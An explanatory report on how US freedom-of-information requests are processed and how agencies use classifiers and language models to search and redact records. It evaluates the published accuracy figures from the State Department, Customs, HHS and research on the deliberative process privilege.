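# AI in freedom-of-information offices: delay, over-redaction and how to detect them

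## What happens to a freedom-of-information request, and where can software act on it?

The 1966 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, which must release them unless one of the law's nine exemptions applies. The number of requests has grown fast, from more than 1.5 million in fiscal year 2024 (Baron and Wilczek, *FOIA's Future*, 2026) to a record 1.7 million the following year (Adam Marshall, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, 2026).

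Agencies have started to use software, some of it labelled artificial intelligence, to keep up. In a government self-assessment that Baron and Wilczek cite, 18.6% of agencies reported using some form of AI in their FOIA work. Most of it was fairly ordinary "e-discovery" software, made to sift electronic documents for lawsuits, which searches by keyword, removes duplicates and blacks out social security numbers. The act does not reserve this work for people. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, which contains the act, defines a search as a review of records "manually or by automated means". But agencies that build AI systems for FOIA work must still meet the established legal requirements for searches and responses, as Coyle (2026) points out in *AI Meets FOIA Law*.

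An invented request shows where those requirements apply. On Monday 2 June 2025, a reporter asks a federal safety agency for all its emails from January to April 2025 about a grain elevator inspection programme that the agency cancelled on 14 March.

### Receipt and sorting

The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply and to tell the reporter its decision. Excluding weekends and public holidays, the deadline is 1 July. If the request first goes to the wrong office, the 20 days may start up to ten days later. The agency may pause the count once to ask the reporter for information, and may also pause it to settle a question about fees. The count resumes when the reporter replies.

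In "unusual circumstances" the agency can give written notice that it needs ten more working days, for a total of 30, which moves the deadline to 16 July. The U.S. Code lists three such circumstances: the records are in a separate office, there are a great many of them, or another agency or another part of the same agency has a substantial interest in the answer. If the agency needs more than 30 days, it must give the reporter a chance to narrow the request or agree on another date. A substantive answer may take many months or years in a substantial number of cases, according to a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee (2024), a panel of officials, academics and requesters. The subcommittee blames scarce resources and notes that many requests leave their subject, period or custodians unclear.

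Agencies may sort requests into tracks by how much work or time they involve. A request for one inspection report would go into a simple track. The reporter's request would probably go into a complex track, behind other large requests, because the agency has to search several mailboxes and review much internal debate. The reporter can also ask for expedited processing on the ground that the public urgently needs the information, and the agency must decide within ten days whether to grant this.

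Software can do a good deal here at little risk. It can log the request, send the acknowledgement and answer questions about its status. A classifier, a program that learns categories from examples people have already labelled, could propose a track from the wording of the request and the page counts of similar ones. A language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, could draft a letter asking which offices the reporter means. Marshall counts acknowledgements, status queries, sorting and de-duplication among the low-risk uses because AI is fairly good at them and mistakes do little damage. That seems right for acknowledgements but less obviously so for the choice of track, since a wrong one can add months.

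### Search and the check for relevance

The traditional method is a keyword search, which staff can narrow by sender, date or subject. The University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* explains that keyword searches return a great many false hits and also miss many relevant records. A search for "grain" and "inspection" would catch every staff newsletter that mentions the programme and miss the email in which a deputy director writes "let's pull the plug before the hearing". Requesters and agencies then disagree over which words to search for, sometimes in court. Baron and Wilczek quote one judge who told an agency that "FOIA requests are not a game of Battleship", meaning that requesters should not have to guess the exact phrase in the records.

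Lawyers in civil litigation have used a better method, predictive coding, for more than a decade. An experienced reviewer marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, a classifier learns which features go with each mark, and the program then sorts the rest. *AI in FOIA Overview*, a presentation by Wittenberg, McKown and MacDonald for the government's Chief FOIA Officers Council, gives an example in which staff mark 10,000 documents out of 100,000. The program codes most of the collection, but it cannot code perhaps 20,000 documents because they are corrupt, in a foreign language or in spreadsheets. A later variant, continuous active learning, does not use a random sample. The reviewer starts at the first document, and the program updates its sorting with each decision.

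Staff could give a language model a description, such as "emails that discuss whether, when or why to end the grain-elevator inspections", and have it check each message against it, without marking a sample first. Baron and Wilczek see no technical barrier to wider use of classifiers in FOIA searches, but they say scepticism is justified about how soon language models will supplement or replace those classifiers.

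Suppose the search finds 4,000 emails. Software removes exact copies, leaving 2,500, and the relevance check cuts these to 300, or 12%. That is within the 10 to 15% that Wittenberg and colleagues give as typical in litigation. Mistakes at this stage are hard for the reporter to notice, because an email that the search missed leaves no visible mark, unlike a redaction, where part of a record is blacked out.

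### Line-by-line review

A reviewer now reads the 300 emails against the exemptions.

| Exemption | What it protects | In the reporter's emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified defence or foreign-policy information | Unlikely |
| 2 | Purely internal personnel rules and practices | Perhaps a leave policy |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | Depends on that statute |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the agency | An elevator operator's cost figures |
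| 5 | Internal memos and letters that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including advice before a decision | Staff arguing over the cancellation |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | An inspector's sick leave |
| 7 | Law-enforcement records, where release would bring one of six listed harms | An open case against an operator |
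| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions | None |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical data about wells | None |

An exemption rarely justifies withholding a whole document. The agency must release any portion that it can reasonably separate from the exempt text, so the Department of Justice tells agencies in its guidance to consider individual portions of a record. For example, one of the emails, dated 3 March, might have four sentences: "The programme cost $2.1 million last year. Inspectors visited eleven sites. I think we should end it before the budget hearing. Call me on my mobile, [number]."

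Software can easily find telephone, passport and social security numbers because they have regular formats that a short formula can match. Baron and Wilczek say that agencies have for some time been able to buy software that finds and redacts such identifiers adequately. Wittenberg and colleagues do not class this "find and redact" function as AI. Redaction still takes a little judgement, because the same pattern matches both a private mobile number and the press office's number, and there is little privacy reason to redact the second.

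The third sentence may fall under the deliberative process privilege, the part of Exemption 5 that protects opinions and advice given before a decision. The privilege is at least arguable because the official wrote the sentence on 3 March, eleven days before the cancellation. It would not be arguable if the same official had written the same words on 3 April, about a decision already made. The sentence alone does not show which case applies, so the reviewer has to know when the agency decided, who the writer was and whether the sentence gives advice or reports a settled policy. The first two sentences look like plain facts that the agency can separate and release, though officials sometimes argue that a selection of facts reveals the advice.

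Since 2016, even when a claim of privilege is sound, an agency may withhold information only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest" that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a court that reads this as requiring "a more particularized inquiry" into the harm release would cause. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the rule against the FBI because its reasons for withholding some of its deliberative records were not specific enough. So the safety agency would have to explain what damage releasing this piece of advice could do now that the programme is gone. A general remark that officials need candour would probably not be enough.

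A classifier can learn from thousands of past redactions which sentences tend to fall under Exemption 5. A language model can follow an instruction to mark advice that predates 14 March and give a reason for each mark. Either can make a first pass. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* already describes this use, and Dent (2026) reports in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that more is coming. But a sentence's similarity to earlier redactions is weak evidence that releasing it would cause harm today. Baron and Wilczek, who are optimistic about the technology, concede that a program able to judge foreseeable harm may for now be "a bridge too far", and that no current tool for filtering exempt text removes the need for human quality control.

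### Consultation, release and appeal

Some of the 300 emails quote officials at the Department of Agriculture, so the safety agency asks that department for its view. The statute requires such consultation to proceed "with all practicable speed". Software can find email addresses from outside the agency and send the relevant pages to the department, but the wait depends on the department's queue.

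The agency then makes its determination and must make the records available promptly. FOIA Wiki's *Releasing Records* reports that, according to the appeals court in Washington, this typically means days or a few weeks. The agency must show on the released page how much it deleted and under which exemption, and estimate the volume of what it denied, unless doing so would cause the harm that the exemption guards against. Any denial notice must also give the name and position of each person responsible for the denial. A language model can draft all this, but a person is still responsible for the redactions that a program proposed.

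The reporter has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, which has 20 working days to rule. The reporter can also ask the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, to mediate. The reporter can then sue. The judge considers the matter afresh, may read the unredacted pages in private and puts the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency misses its original deadline, the reporter may sue without appealing first.

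Software could also link these stages, with one program interpreting the request, others searching and proposing redactions, and another writing the letter. Such a system is called "agentic" if it chooses its own next steps. Baron and Wilczek imagine an AI liaison that guides each request from first question to appeal, but they knew of no agentic system in FOIA work when they wrote. There are also few rules for such systems. A subcommittee that included Marshall called in 2024 for Justice Department guidance on AI in FOIA processing, but none had appeared by September 2026.

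The United Kingdom and the Netherlands have comparable laws. The British act also gives authorities 20 working days to respond, or longer when they must weigh the public interest, and an independent regulator can order release. The Dutch Open Government Act allows four weeks, plus a two-week extension. A requester who disagrees with the decision can object to the authority and then go to an administrative court.

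### Overload, slow-walking and obstruction

Suppose the reporter hears nothing until March 2026. The most ordinary explanation is honest overload, meaning the office had more work than its staff could finish in time and took requests in their proper order. There is plenty of evidence for overload in general. Baron and Wilczek report that the federal backlog, which counts requests still open after the legal deadline, rose from 71,790 in fiscal year 2012 to 222,328 in 2024. At 25 large departments and agencies, full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 while backlogs rose by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

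Slow-walking means deliberately delaying an answer that the agency could have given sooner. If the 300 emails were ready in August and an official held them until the budget hearing was over, the agency slow-walked the request, however long its queue. Over-redaction is withholding text that the law requires the agency to release, such as the sentence about the eleven sites. It implies nothing about motive. A tired reviewer can do it, or a cautious lawyer, or a badly adjusted program. (The opposite mistake, under-redaction, would be to release the inspector's sick leave.)

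Obstruction is delay or withholding that serves to keep information from the public and that neither the law nor the workload explains. It is the most serious of these charges and needs the most proof. A mistaken redaction that the agency corrects when someone points it out does not qualify, but a pattern of late or blacked-out answers on embarrassing subjects might, if staffing and the exemptions cannot account for it.

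Overload is only a partial defence for delay. A court can give an agency more time in "exceptional circumstances", but under the U.S. Code a predictable workload does not qualify unless the agency shows reasonable progress in reducing its backlog. The number of people who work in a FOIA office is also a choice. Baron and Wilczek assume that the law's long-standing troubles come from a mismatch of scale and not from bad faith, but they do so while "putting the present moment aside", and they also describe a degree of politicisation without precedent in the act's 60 years. The Food and Drug Administration once told a court that it needed 55 years to process one request for vaccine data. It is impossible to tell from that estimate alone whether the agency simply lacked reviewers or did not want to hire more.

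## What have agencies tried, and what did they measure?

The most complete figures on automated review in the US government come from a State Department project outside ordinary FOIA work. In October 2022 the department began testing whether a classifier could help decide which old diplomatic cables, formal messages between Washington and its embassies, to declassify. It later started two pilots for FOIA requests. By 2026 Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had turned to software that proposes redactions, but have published much less about how well it works.

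### Declassifying diplomatic cables

Under an executive order, classified records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency reviews and exempts them. These exemptions are separate from FOIA's nine, but a record that stays classified would usually fall under FOIA's Exemption 1.

State Department reviewers used to open each cable and click to declassify or exempt it, handling about 100,000 cables a year. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the department's review division, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that the number would pass 650,000 by 2030. According to Eric Stein, then the deputy assistant secretary in charge of State's records, reviewers declassified 98 to 99% of what they read. Stein and two colleagues described the department's pilot to the FOIA Advisory Committee in September 2023 and were fairly candid about its weak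 points (transcript in OGIS, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023).

Five data scientists spent three months on the pilot. They trained the classifier on reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions on cables from 1995 and 1996. Then they ran it on just over 78,000 cables from 1997 and compared its answers with reviewers' 2022 decisions on that year's cables. Stein recalled that the first few results were only 50 to 60% accurate. Accuracy improved as the team rethought which terms were still sensitive after 25 years and cleaned up the data, including the names of embassies and consulates.

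The classifier gives every cable a score from 0 to 1. Cables that resemble those reviewers declassified score near 0, and cables that resemble those they exempted score near 1. State set the cut-offs at 0.10 and 0.90. A cable that scores 0.04 goes into the "declassify" pile and one that scores 0.95 goes into the "exempt" pile, but one that scores 0.89 still goes to a person. Moving the cut-offs closer to 0 and 1 would give people more cables to read and should leave fewer mistakes in the two automatic piles. Reviewers also check every cable in the "exempt" pile and a random sample of the "declassify" pile.

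Cables are unusually well suited to automated classification. They have standard headers, tags and captions, they need no scanning, and the State Department had years of past decisions for the classifier to learn from. Stein thought the same model would probably start to fail on an email with two or three kinds of attachment.

State Department officials have described the results in several ways. Gio Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, told the committee that the pilot reached about 96% agreement with human reviewers. According to Federal News Network, Stein told a conference a month later that the model was 97% as accurate as people and that some of the other 3% came from faulty data. Charlston said that in the 1997 test the model was right in 99.29% of its decisions to declassify a cable and 81.43% of its decisions to keep one secret.

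Charlston's split is much more informative than the overall figure. If reviewers declassify 98 or 99 cables out of every 100, a rule that declassified everything would agree with them 98 or 99% of the time, slightly more often than the model did. Such a rule would be useless because it would release the one or two cables in each hundred that reviewers wanted to protect. The model is useful only if it can find those cables. By that standard, its precision of 81.43% (the share of cables it flagged that reviewers had exempted) is respectable, since reviewers would have exempted only one or two of every hundred cables picked at random. But reviewers had released nearly one in five of the cables that the model would have withheld. Charlston called the model "overprotective" by design.

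The first live run, in 2023, used cables from 1998. The computer sorted 121,536 cables in 20 minutes, marking 72,891 to declassify and 1,427 to exempt, and leaving 47,218 for people to decide. Reviewers then checked some of the results, the data scientists retrained the model, and a second sort left far fewer cables undecided. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by State Department staff, gives the results of both checks.

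| 1998 cables | First sort | Second sort, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share left for people to decide | 39% | 8% |
| "Declassify" pile: cables checked | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| "Declassify" pile: reviewers agreed | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| "Exempt" pile: cables checked | 1,427 | 405 |
| "Exempt" pile: reviewers agreed | 86.9% | 58.1% |

After retraining, the model put about 91% of the cables, or roughly 110,000, in the "declassify" pile. If the sample's 99.5% held for the whole pile, reviewers would have kept about 550 of those cables secret. The whole process kept about 2% of the 1998 cables secret, or some 2,400. So the model may have marked for release one sensitive cable for every four or five that the department protected. These estimates are rough because they use rounded percentages, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of the 550.

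Jason Baron, a committee member and co-author of the Baron and Wilczek paper, raised a similar worry. He told Stein that 98% accuracy on a million documents leaves 20,000 errors. Stein replied that people make mistakes too, and asked whether the department should then release nothing. That is a fair reply, but supporting it requires a figure for how often two human reviewers disagree about the same cable, which Stehle and colleagues do not give.

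The fall from 86.9% to 58.1% is harder to interpret. Reviewers wanted to release about 170 of the 405 cables that the model had marked as exempt. Stehle and colleagues say the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and that the problem went away once the department reinforced its policy with them. That may well be right, but the department settled the disagreement by correcting the reviewers, and outsiders cannot check whether the model's markings or the reviewers' decisions followed the guidance.

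All these percentages measure how often the model agreed with reviewers, not whether the reviewers were right. To train the model, Stein's team assumed that the earlier human decisions were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect". If reviewers in 2020 had wrongly withheld every cable about an arms sale, a model that learned to do the same would agree with them on all those cables and repeat their mistake. At the meeting Lauren Harper, then of the National Security Archive, a group of historians that often requests State's cables, asked whether State's FOIA work would learn from decisions that requesters had appealed or taken to court. Stein called it "a great idea" and said that State had not done it. Appeals and lawsuits are far rarer than ordinary decisions, but in each of them someone has re-examined the original reviewer's judgement.

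State spent about $400,000 to develop and train the tool, according to Federal News Network. By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables. In slides from that month, *AI Pilot Results* (2024), State Department officials claimed an 80% cut in the volume people had to review. Stehle and colleagues also give 80%, but as a saving in reviewers' time. The two savings may differ, because the cables left for people are the doubtful ones, which presumably take longest to read. Charlston had earlier estimated a labour saving of over 60%, even after including the data scientists' hours. That is close to the 61% of cables the model had sorted by then, so State may have based the estimate on the number of cables sorted instead of timing its reviewers.

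The public gained from the project because, in late 2023, the State Department began posting the declassified cables on its FOIA website without waiting for requests. The first batch included a report from the embassy in Sofia on discord in the Bulgarian Socialist Party and a summary of Madeleine Albright's meeting with Nelson Mandela.

This task differs greatly from FOIA redaction. The model sorts whole cables by whether their contents still need protection after 25 years, and nearly all of them don't. A FOIA reviewer has to consider nine exemptions for each portion of a document that may be only a few months old. Stehle and colleagues note that cables seldom contain personal correspondence and so seldom need redactions. Stein told the committee that software could handle names, email accounts and some other private data but was not ready to apply the more nuanced exemptions, particularly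 Exemption 5, because of the foreseeable-harm test. He also acknowledged requesters' fear that a model would "B5 everything and nothing will ever come out again".

### State's two FOIA pilots

State therefore aimed its FOIA pilots at the stages before redaction. Both began in June 2023, with an end date in February 2024.

One State Department pilot was meant to help requesters. Someone who typed a subject into the department's website would see records it had already released, and perhaps a list of pending requests on the same subject. They might then narrow their request or find they didn't need to file one.

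The other pilot concerned searches. After a major event, State receives many similar requests, and its staff have mostly searched for each one separately. The pilot would group these requests and run one search for all of them in the department's central archive, using machine learning to pick out the records most likely to be relevant. This could save a lot of work, since the archive held more than 3 billion records in 2023 and grew by over 2 million a day. But a poor search would affect every requester in the group.

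The FOIA office needed the help. Stehle and colleagues report that in fiscal year 2023 it received 15,713 new requests and processed 12,576, with 268 full-time staff and costs of $65.2 million. The average request took 190 days, according to the department's slides.

The State Department had no results to report in September 2023. The work led to the 360 FOIA Matching Tool, which was still in testing and implementation in June 2024, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024). Stehle and colleagues list customer experience, the adequacy of searches and less duplication as the areas of focus, but give no results for them.

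State could test the search tool without much difficulty by running it on old requests for which staff had already found the relevant records and counting the share of those records it finds. This share would be the tool's recall relative to what staff had found, since they will have missed some records too. For the website, State could count how many visitors found what they wanted among released records and how many narrowed their requests.

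### Customs and Border Protection

Customs is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which received more than 1 million of the record 1.7 million federal FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. DHS processed nearly as many requests as it received, but the number pending still rose from 221,068 to 245,572 over the year.

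On 26 September 2026 the Washington Post reported that Customs would use Google's AI tools to recommend redactions, a plan it had found in documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Dent's summary of the report, DHS intended by the end of that month to use AI on the documents for over 10% of its FOIA requests. That would be about 100,000 to 140,000 requests, or 6 to 8% of those the federal government receives in a year. Employees would review the recommendations so that the requester receives "accurate and complete" information. DHS expected the automation "to significantly reduce processing times".

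This is a forecast, and it is unclear whether the tool went live on time. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarised the same Post report two days after it appeared and wrote that Customs "is acquiring" the tool, which suggests routine use had not begun. FedScoop had already found what may be the same project in DHS's public AI inventory. The entry describes a tool to "streamline the identification and redaction of sensitive content" in FOIA documents. DHS listed it as pre-deployment and did not class it as high-impact, which would have required stricter risk management.

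Neither Dent nor Yildirim mentions any test of the tool's accuracy. If the tool wrongly flagged just one passage in each request and reviewers caught nine out of ten of these mistakes, between 10,000 and 14,000 requesters would still receive a wrongful redaction. With fewer staff, reviewers might not catch that many. FedScoop counts more than 600 FOIA specialists who have left the government since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from DHS.

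Customs also has an older tool, RelativityOne, for an earlier stage of the work. It is a commercial platform for reviewing large sets of documents, and DHS (2025) listed it as in use in several parts of the department for lawsuits, FOIA and other large reviews. In 2024 the DHS Privacy Office approved an analysis that covers its use in Customs's FOIA division. According to FedScoop, the platform has a feature that "learns" from reviewers' decisions about which documents are relevant and then "can independently" tag others, which sounds like predictive coding.

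The public inventory describes RelativityOne only as a knowledge retrieval system. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained to FedScoop that DHS had left out the capability most likely to trigger a high-impact review.

Predictive coding is a well-tried method, so the main uncertainty is how well Customs has set it up and whether anyone checks the documents it rejects. Customs could estimate how many relevant documents the program misses by having someone read a random sample of the rejects. For example, if the program tags 1,000 documents as relevant, all correctly, and 50,000 as irrelevant, a reviewer might read 500 of the rejects and find five relevant ones. At that 1% rate, the program has missed about 500 relevant documents. Its recall is then about two-thirds (1,000 of 1,500), even though about 99% of its rejections were correct. FedScoop reports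 no recall figure for Customs.

### The HHS fact sheet

HHS has published more numbers than Customs, though most are about speed. MeriTalk reported that on 24 November 2026 HHS launched a public website of agency records and gave details of a FOIA pilot that runs from search to delivery. HHS calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI and not a description of the system's capability. Two months earlier, the Post had reported that HHS and an unnamed contractor were developing a redaction tool called FRED, which may be the same system.

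According to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the system reads many file formats, identifies duplicates, helps judge which records are relevant and proposes redactions for privacy, trade secrets and other reasons in the statute. It gives a reason for each decision and draws on agency guidance and the requirements of each case. The system does the first-level review, and HHS states that its analysts review and approve every suggestion at the second level.

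In the main case study, the system processed 1,102 documents, or 13,089 pages, in 8 hours and 4 minutes. It applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page and five a second. Eleven a page could be reasonable for patient complaints or a list of private addresses, but would be very high for emails about policy. HHS does not describe the records, so the redaction rate alone is not evidence of over-redaction.

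One of HHS's two claims about accuracy is that "in the pages manually reviewed" the system missed no name, personal address or identifying number. This is good news about under-redaction if the sample was large enough, but HHS does not give its size or explain how it chose the pages. If reviewers checked 100 random pages and found no misses, the true share of pages with a miss could still be as high as 3%, or about 390 pages in this batch, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of pages checked. If they checked 1,000, the limit would fall to 0.3%, or about 39 pages.

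The claim that the system missed no identifiers doesn't show whether it over-redacted, since a program that completely blacked out all 13,089 pages would also miss none. The part about names is a little worrying because FOIA does not protect every name. Exemption 6 would seldom cover the name of a senior official who signed a letter, for example. If the system really left no name visible, it may have removed quite a few that the public is entitled to see.

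The other claim is that records submitted for HHS's review "have met the highest accuracy standard (<5% error rate)". HHS does not define an error or give the total from which it calculated the percentage. In the main case study, a 5% error rate would mean about 7,400 wrong redactions, about 650 pages with errors or 55 documents with errors, depending on which HHS counted. If HHS counts only missed identifiers, the rate excludes over-redaction. On the reading least favourable to the system, 7,400 wrongful redactions, precision would be 95%, but calculating the false-positive rate would also require the number of releasable passages in the records.

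The claim that analysts approve every suggestion is also hard to reconcile with a result reported only for the pages that people reviewed, which implies that there were pages nobody reviewed. The batch may have been a speed test that never went to a requester. If it was a real response, analysts had 148,813 suggestions to approve, which would take 124 hours at three seconds each.

HHS gives speeds for its remaining examples but no measure of accuracy. A separate test covered 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes, "with maximum accuracy around the clock". The system also reviewed a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in two and a half minutes and 231,457 cells in a few days. Some cells contained a single piece of data, others a narrative of more than 1,100 words. HHS gives no human baseline for any of these examples and estimates only that people would have needed "voluminous reviewer-days" for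 the main batch.

A better test would start with pages that experienced reviewers had redacted without seeing the system's suggestions. HHS could then count the exempt passages that the system missed and the releasable passages that it blacked out, and publish both counts. Having two people redact each page independently would also help, because they will sometimes disagree and the system can't match both when they do.

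### Other agencies and the adoption figures

The Post found similar tools elsewhere. The Interior Department uses Microsoft software to redact text that may be covered by attorney-client privilege, which falls under Exemption 5. Identifying privileged text is harder than finding phone numbers, because a lawyer's name on an email does not make the email legal advice. The Justice Department uses Veritone's aiWARE to redact video. Dent and Yildirim, who summarise these findings, give no accuracy figures for either tool. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, also has redaction tools among its low-impact AI uses, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, but they may not be for FOIA requests.

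The National Archives, which houses the federal FOIA ombudsman, lists a "FOIA Discovery AI Pilot" in its *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*. The pilot would find relevant records and redact sensitive data to reduce backlogs and bottlenecks in manual review. An earlier version of the inventory described what sounds like the same system, already in testing, which would search by similarity of content and redact automatically. That description appears in MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA*, for which volunteers read more than a hundred annual reports that agencies had filed in 2023 and 2024. The Archives had also reported that a lack of money was holding back its FOIA tools.

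How common this is is hard to tell. Baron and Wilczek's figure of 18.6% of agencies using AI in FOIA work matches the "nearly 19%" in a 2025 National Archives report. Hansen, who covered that report for MeriTalk, writes that about 78% of agencies do not use AI or machine learning to search for records, while nearly 74% use e-discovery tools. Many e-discovery products have machine learning built in, so an agency could use it without counting itself among the 19%. Harper, who had by then moved to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, told MuckRock that agencies use the term AI very broadly for these products, and that two agencies with the same software may have paid for different features. The true share could be well above or below 19%, depending on what counts as using AI.

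The share also counts agencies rather than requests, so a small commission that receives 60 requests a year has the same weight as DHS, which receives a million. If the Customs plan goes ahead, the share of agencies that use AI will hardly change, but AI will be used in answering more than 100,000 additional requests.

The 19% figure also predates the Customs and HHS projects, so it probably understates use at the end of 2026. Vendors expect growth. Nearly 40 took part in a government showcase of FOIA technology in 2026, and FedScoop reports that almost 85% of them promoted AI features, such as redaction, relevance checks and chatbots for requesters. DHS has since announced plans to buy customised FOIA software with AI tools from the consulting firm Deloitte.

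Only State has published separate accuracy figures for decisions to release and decisions to withhold, and those are for whole cables.

| Pilot | What the agency measured | What it left unmeasured or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| State: declassifying cables | Agreement with reviewers: about 96 to 97% overall in the pilot; in the live run, 99.5 to 99.9% on "declassify" and 58.1 to 86.9% on "exempt"; volume and cost | Correctness judged by appeals or court rulings; disagreement between human reviewers; redaction within a document |
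| State: FOIA search and help for requesters | No results reported | Recall; time saved; requests narrowed or avoided |
| Customs: Google redaction tool | Only a planned volume, 100,000 to 140,000 requests | Precision; recall; false-positive rate; actual processing time |
| Customs: RelativityOne | No results reported | Recall, especially among documents tagged irrelevant |
| HHS: "SI" pilot | Pages, redactions and hours; no identifier missed in the pages checked; "<5% error rate" | Over-redaction; the meaning of "error"; the number of pages checked; analysts' time |
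| Interior, Justice and the National Archives | No results reported | Accuracy of any kind; effect on waiting times |

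## How accurately can a model tell exempt text from releasable text?

Much of the public evidence on how accurately models judge passages within a document, rather than whole cables, comes from four experiments on the deliberative process privilege. All four use the same small collection of Clinton White House papers. In the latest, from May 2026, a language model small enough to run on an agency's own computer found 80% of the deliberative sentences but wrongly flagged about 27% of the other sentences.

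Suppose a memo has 100 sentences, of which 20 are exempt, and a program flags 30 sentences, of which 15 are exempt. Its recall is 75%, because it found 15 of the 20 exempt sentences. Its precision is 50%, because 15 of its 30 flags are right. Its false-positive rate is 19%, because it flagged 15 of the 80 releasable sentences. The false-positive rate matters most to a requester, because it is the share of releasable text that the agency will black out if nobody corrects the program.

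### The Clinton White House papers

Researchers can rarely study privileged text, because agencies black it out before release. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) avoided this problem in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* by using presidential records. A president can restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years, but after that the archives cannot withhold it under Exemption 5. The Clinton library's website therefore shows the kind of internal advice that an agency would redact today. The researchers chose 509 documents from the files of two domestic policy officials, Cynthia Rice and Elena Kagan.

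Jason Baron, a FOIA lawyer, marked each paragraph as exempt or releasable. A second FOIA lawyer independently marked 447 of the same paragraphs, and the two agreed on 372, or 83%. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the second lawyer wanted to withhold a paragraph that Baron would have released.

This comparison between two lawyers is the nearest thing to a human baseline in these experiments. If Baron's marks are treated as correct, the second lawyer had a recall of 96%, a precision of 70% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Many of the disputes concerned talking points for officials' public appearances, which courts have treated inconsistently. The lawyers then met and settled all 75 disputes, 62 of them in favour of withholding.

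### The first classifiers, 2021 to 2023

The early scores are now mostly of historical interest, but some of the problems behind them remain. Baron and colleagues trained several classifiers, most of which relied on counts of the words in each paragraph. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives precision and recall equal weight. When the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's files and the same reviewer, the best classifiers scored between 0.70 and 0.84. Marking every paragraph as exempt scored between 0.39 and 0.68. A search for words such as "recommendation" and "candid" found only about a third of the exempt paragraphs.

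The classifiers did much worse on papers from an official they had not been trained on. The best F1 on Rice's papers was 0.71 when the classifier had trained on other paragraphs from her files, but 0.57 when it had trained on Kagan's. Headers and signature blocks, which are obviously not deliberative, inflated even the lower score. In the examples the researchers reported without this text, no classifier applied to a new official or a new reviewer did better than marking everything exempt.

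One possible reason is that a classifier can learn to rely on a memo's topic. In one classifier, "option" and "idea" counted towards exemption, as they should, but so did "vouchers", while "radiation" and "prisoner" counted against it. The last three words relate to a memo's subject and are weak evidence of whether it gives advice. An agency that trains a classifier on one office's redactions may get a program that has partly learned which topics that office worked on.

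Branting, Brown and colleagues (2023) changed the labels in *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records*. Most of them work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and Baron was a co-author. The original labels sometimes depended on text outside the paragraph. For example, Baron had marked a description of an online maths quiz as exempt because it came under the words "The president could:". The MITRE team reviewed each sentence in the collection and labelled it "always deliberative" only if it was deliberative when read alone. They gave that label to a suggestion that the president announce an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service programme, but not to a sentence reporting that up to 20,000 prisoners might be receiving benefits improperly.

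The best of their three classifiers used BERT, an early language model that represents each word in the context of the words around it. It had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.71 on the pooled sentences, which implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. MITRE built it into a prototype called the FOIA Assistant, which highlights passages for an analyst to accept or reject. Several federal agencies were testing the prototype in 2023. MITRE stresses in *Searching for Solutions* that the tool assists with the analysis and does not automate it.

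General-purpose chatbots performed poorly at first. In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (2023), Baron, Rollings and Oard tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 1,719 paragraphs with five prompts. Its best F1 was 0.58, or 0.61 if "unsure" answers counted as "releasable". Marking every paragraph exempt would have scored 0.62, and an earlier trained classifier had reached 0.70.

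GPT-3.5 also gave reasons for its answers, but these were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. The researchers gave it a passage setting out two options for compensating uranium miners with lung cancer, which is plainly policy advice. It produced a justification citing case law when the prompt stated that the passage was deliberative, but it also justified calling the passage factual when the prompt stated that instead. It usually justified wrong answers in this way. GPT-3.5 is very old by 2026 standards, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Still, an agency whose software gives a reason for each redaction, as HHS's does, should check that the reasons are reliable before its reviewers depend on them.

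### The 2026 test

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact*, reused MITRE's sentence labels to test newer models. Their set has 4,502 sentences, of which 1,291 (29%) are deliberative. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap commercial model from Google, with Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model that anyone can download and that they ran on a single graphics card. The small model is useful because agencies often cannot send unreviewed documents to an outside company's servers, for legal or political reasons.

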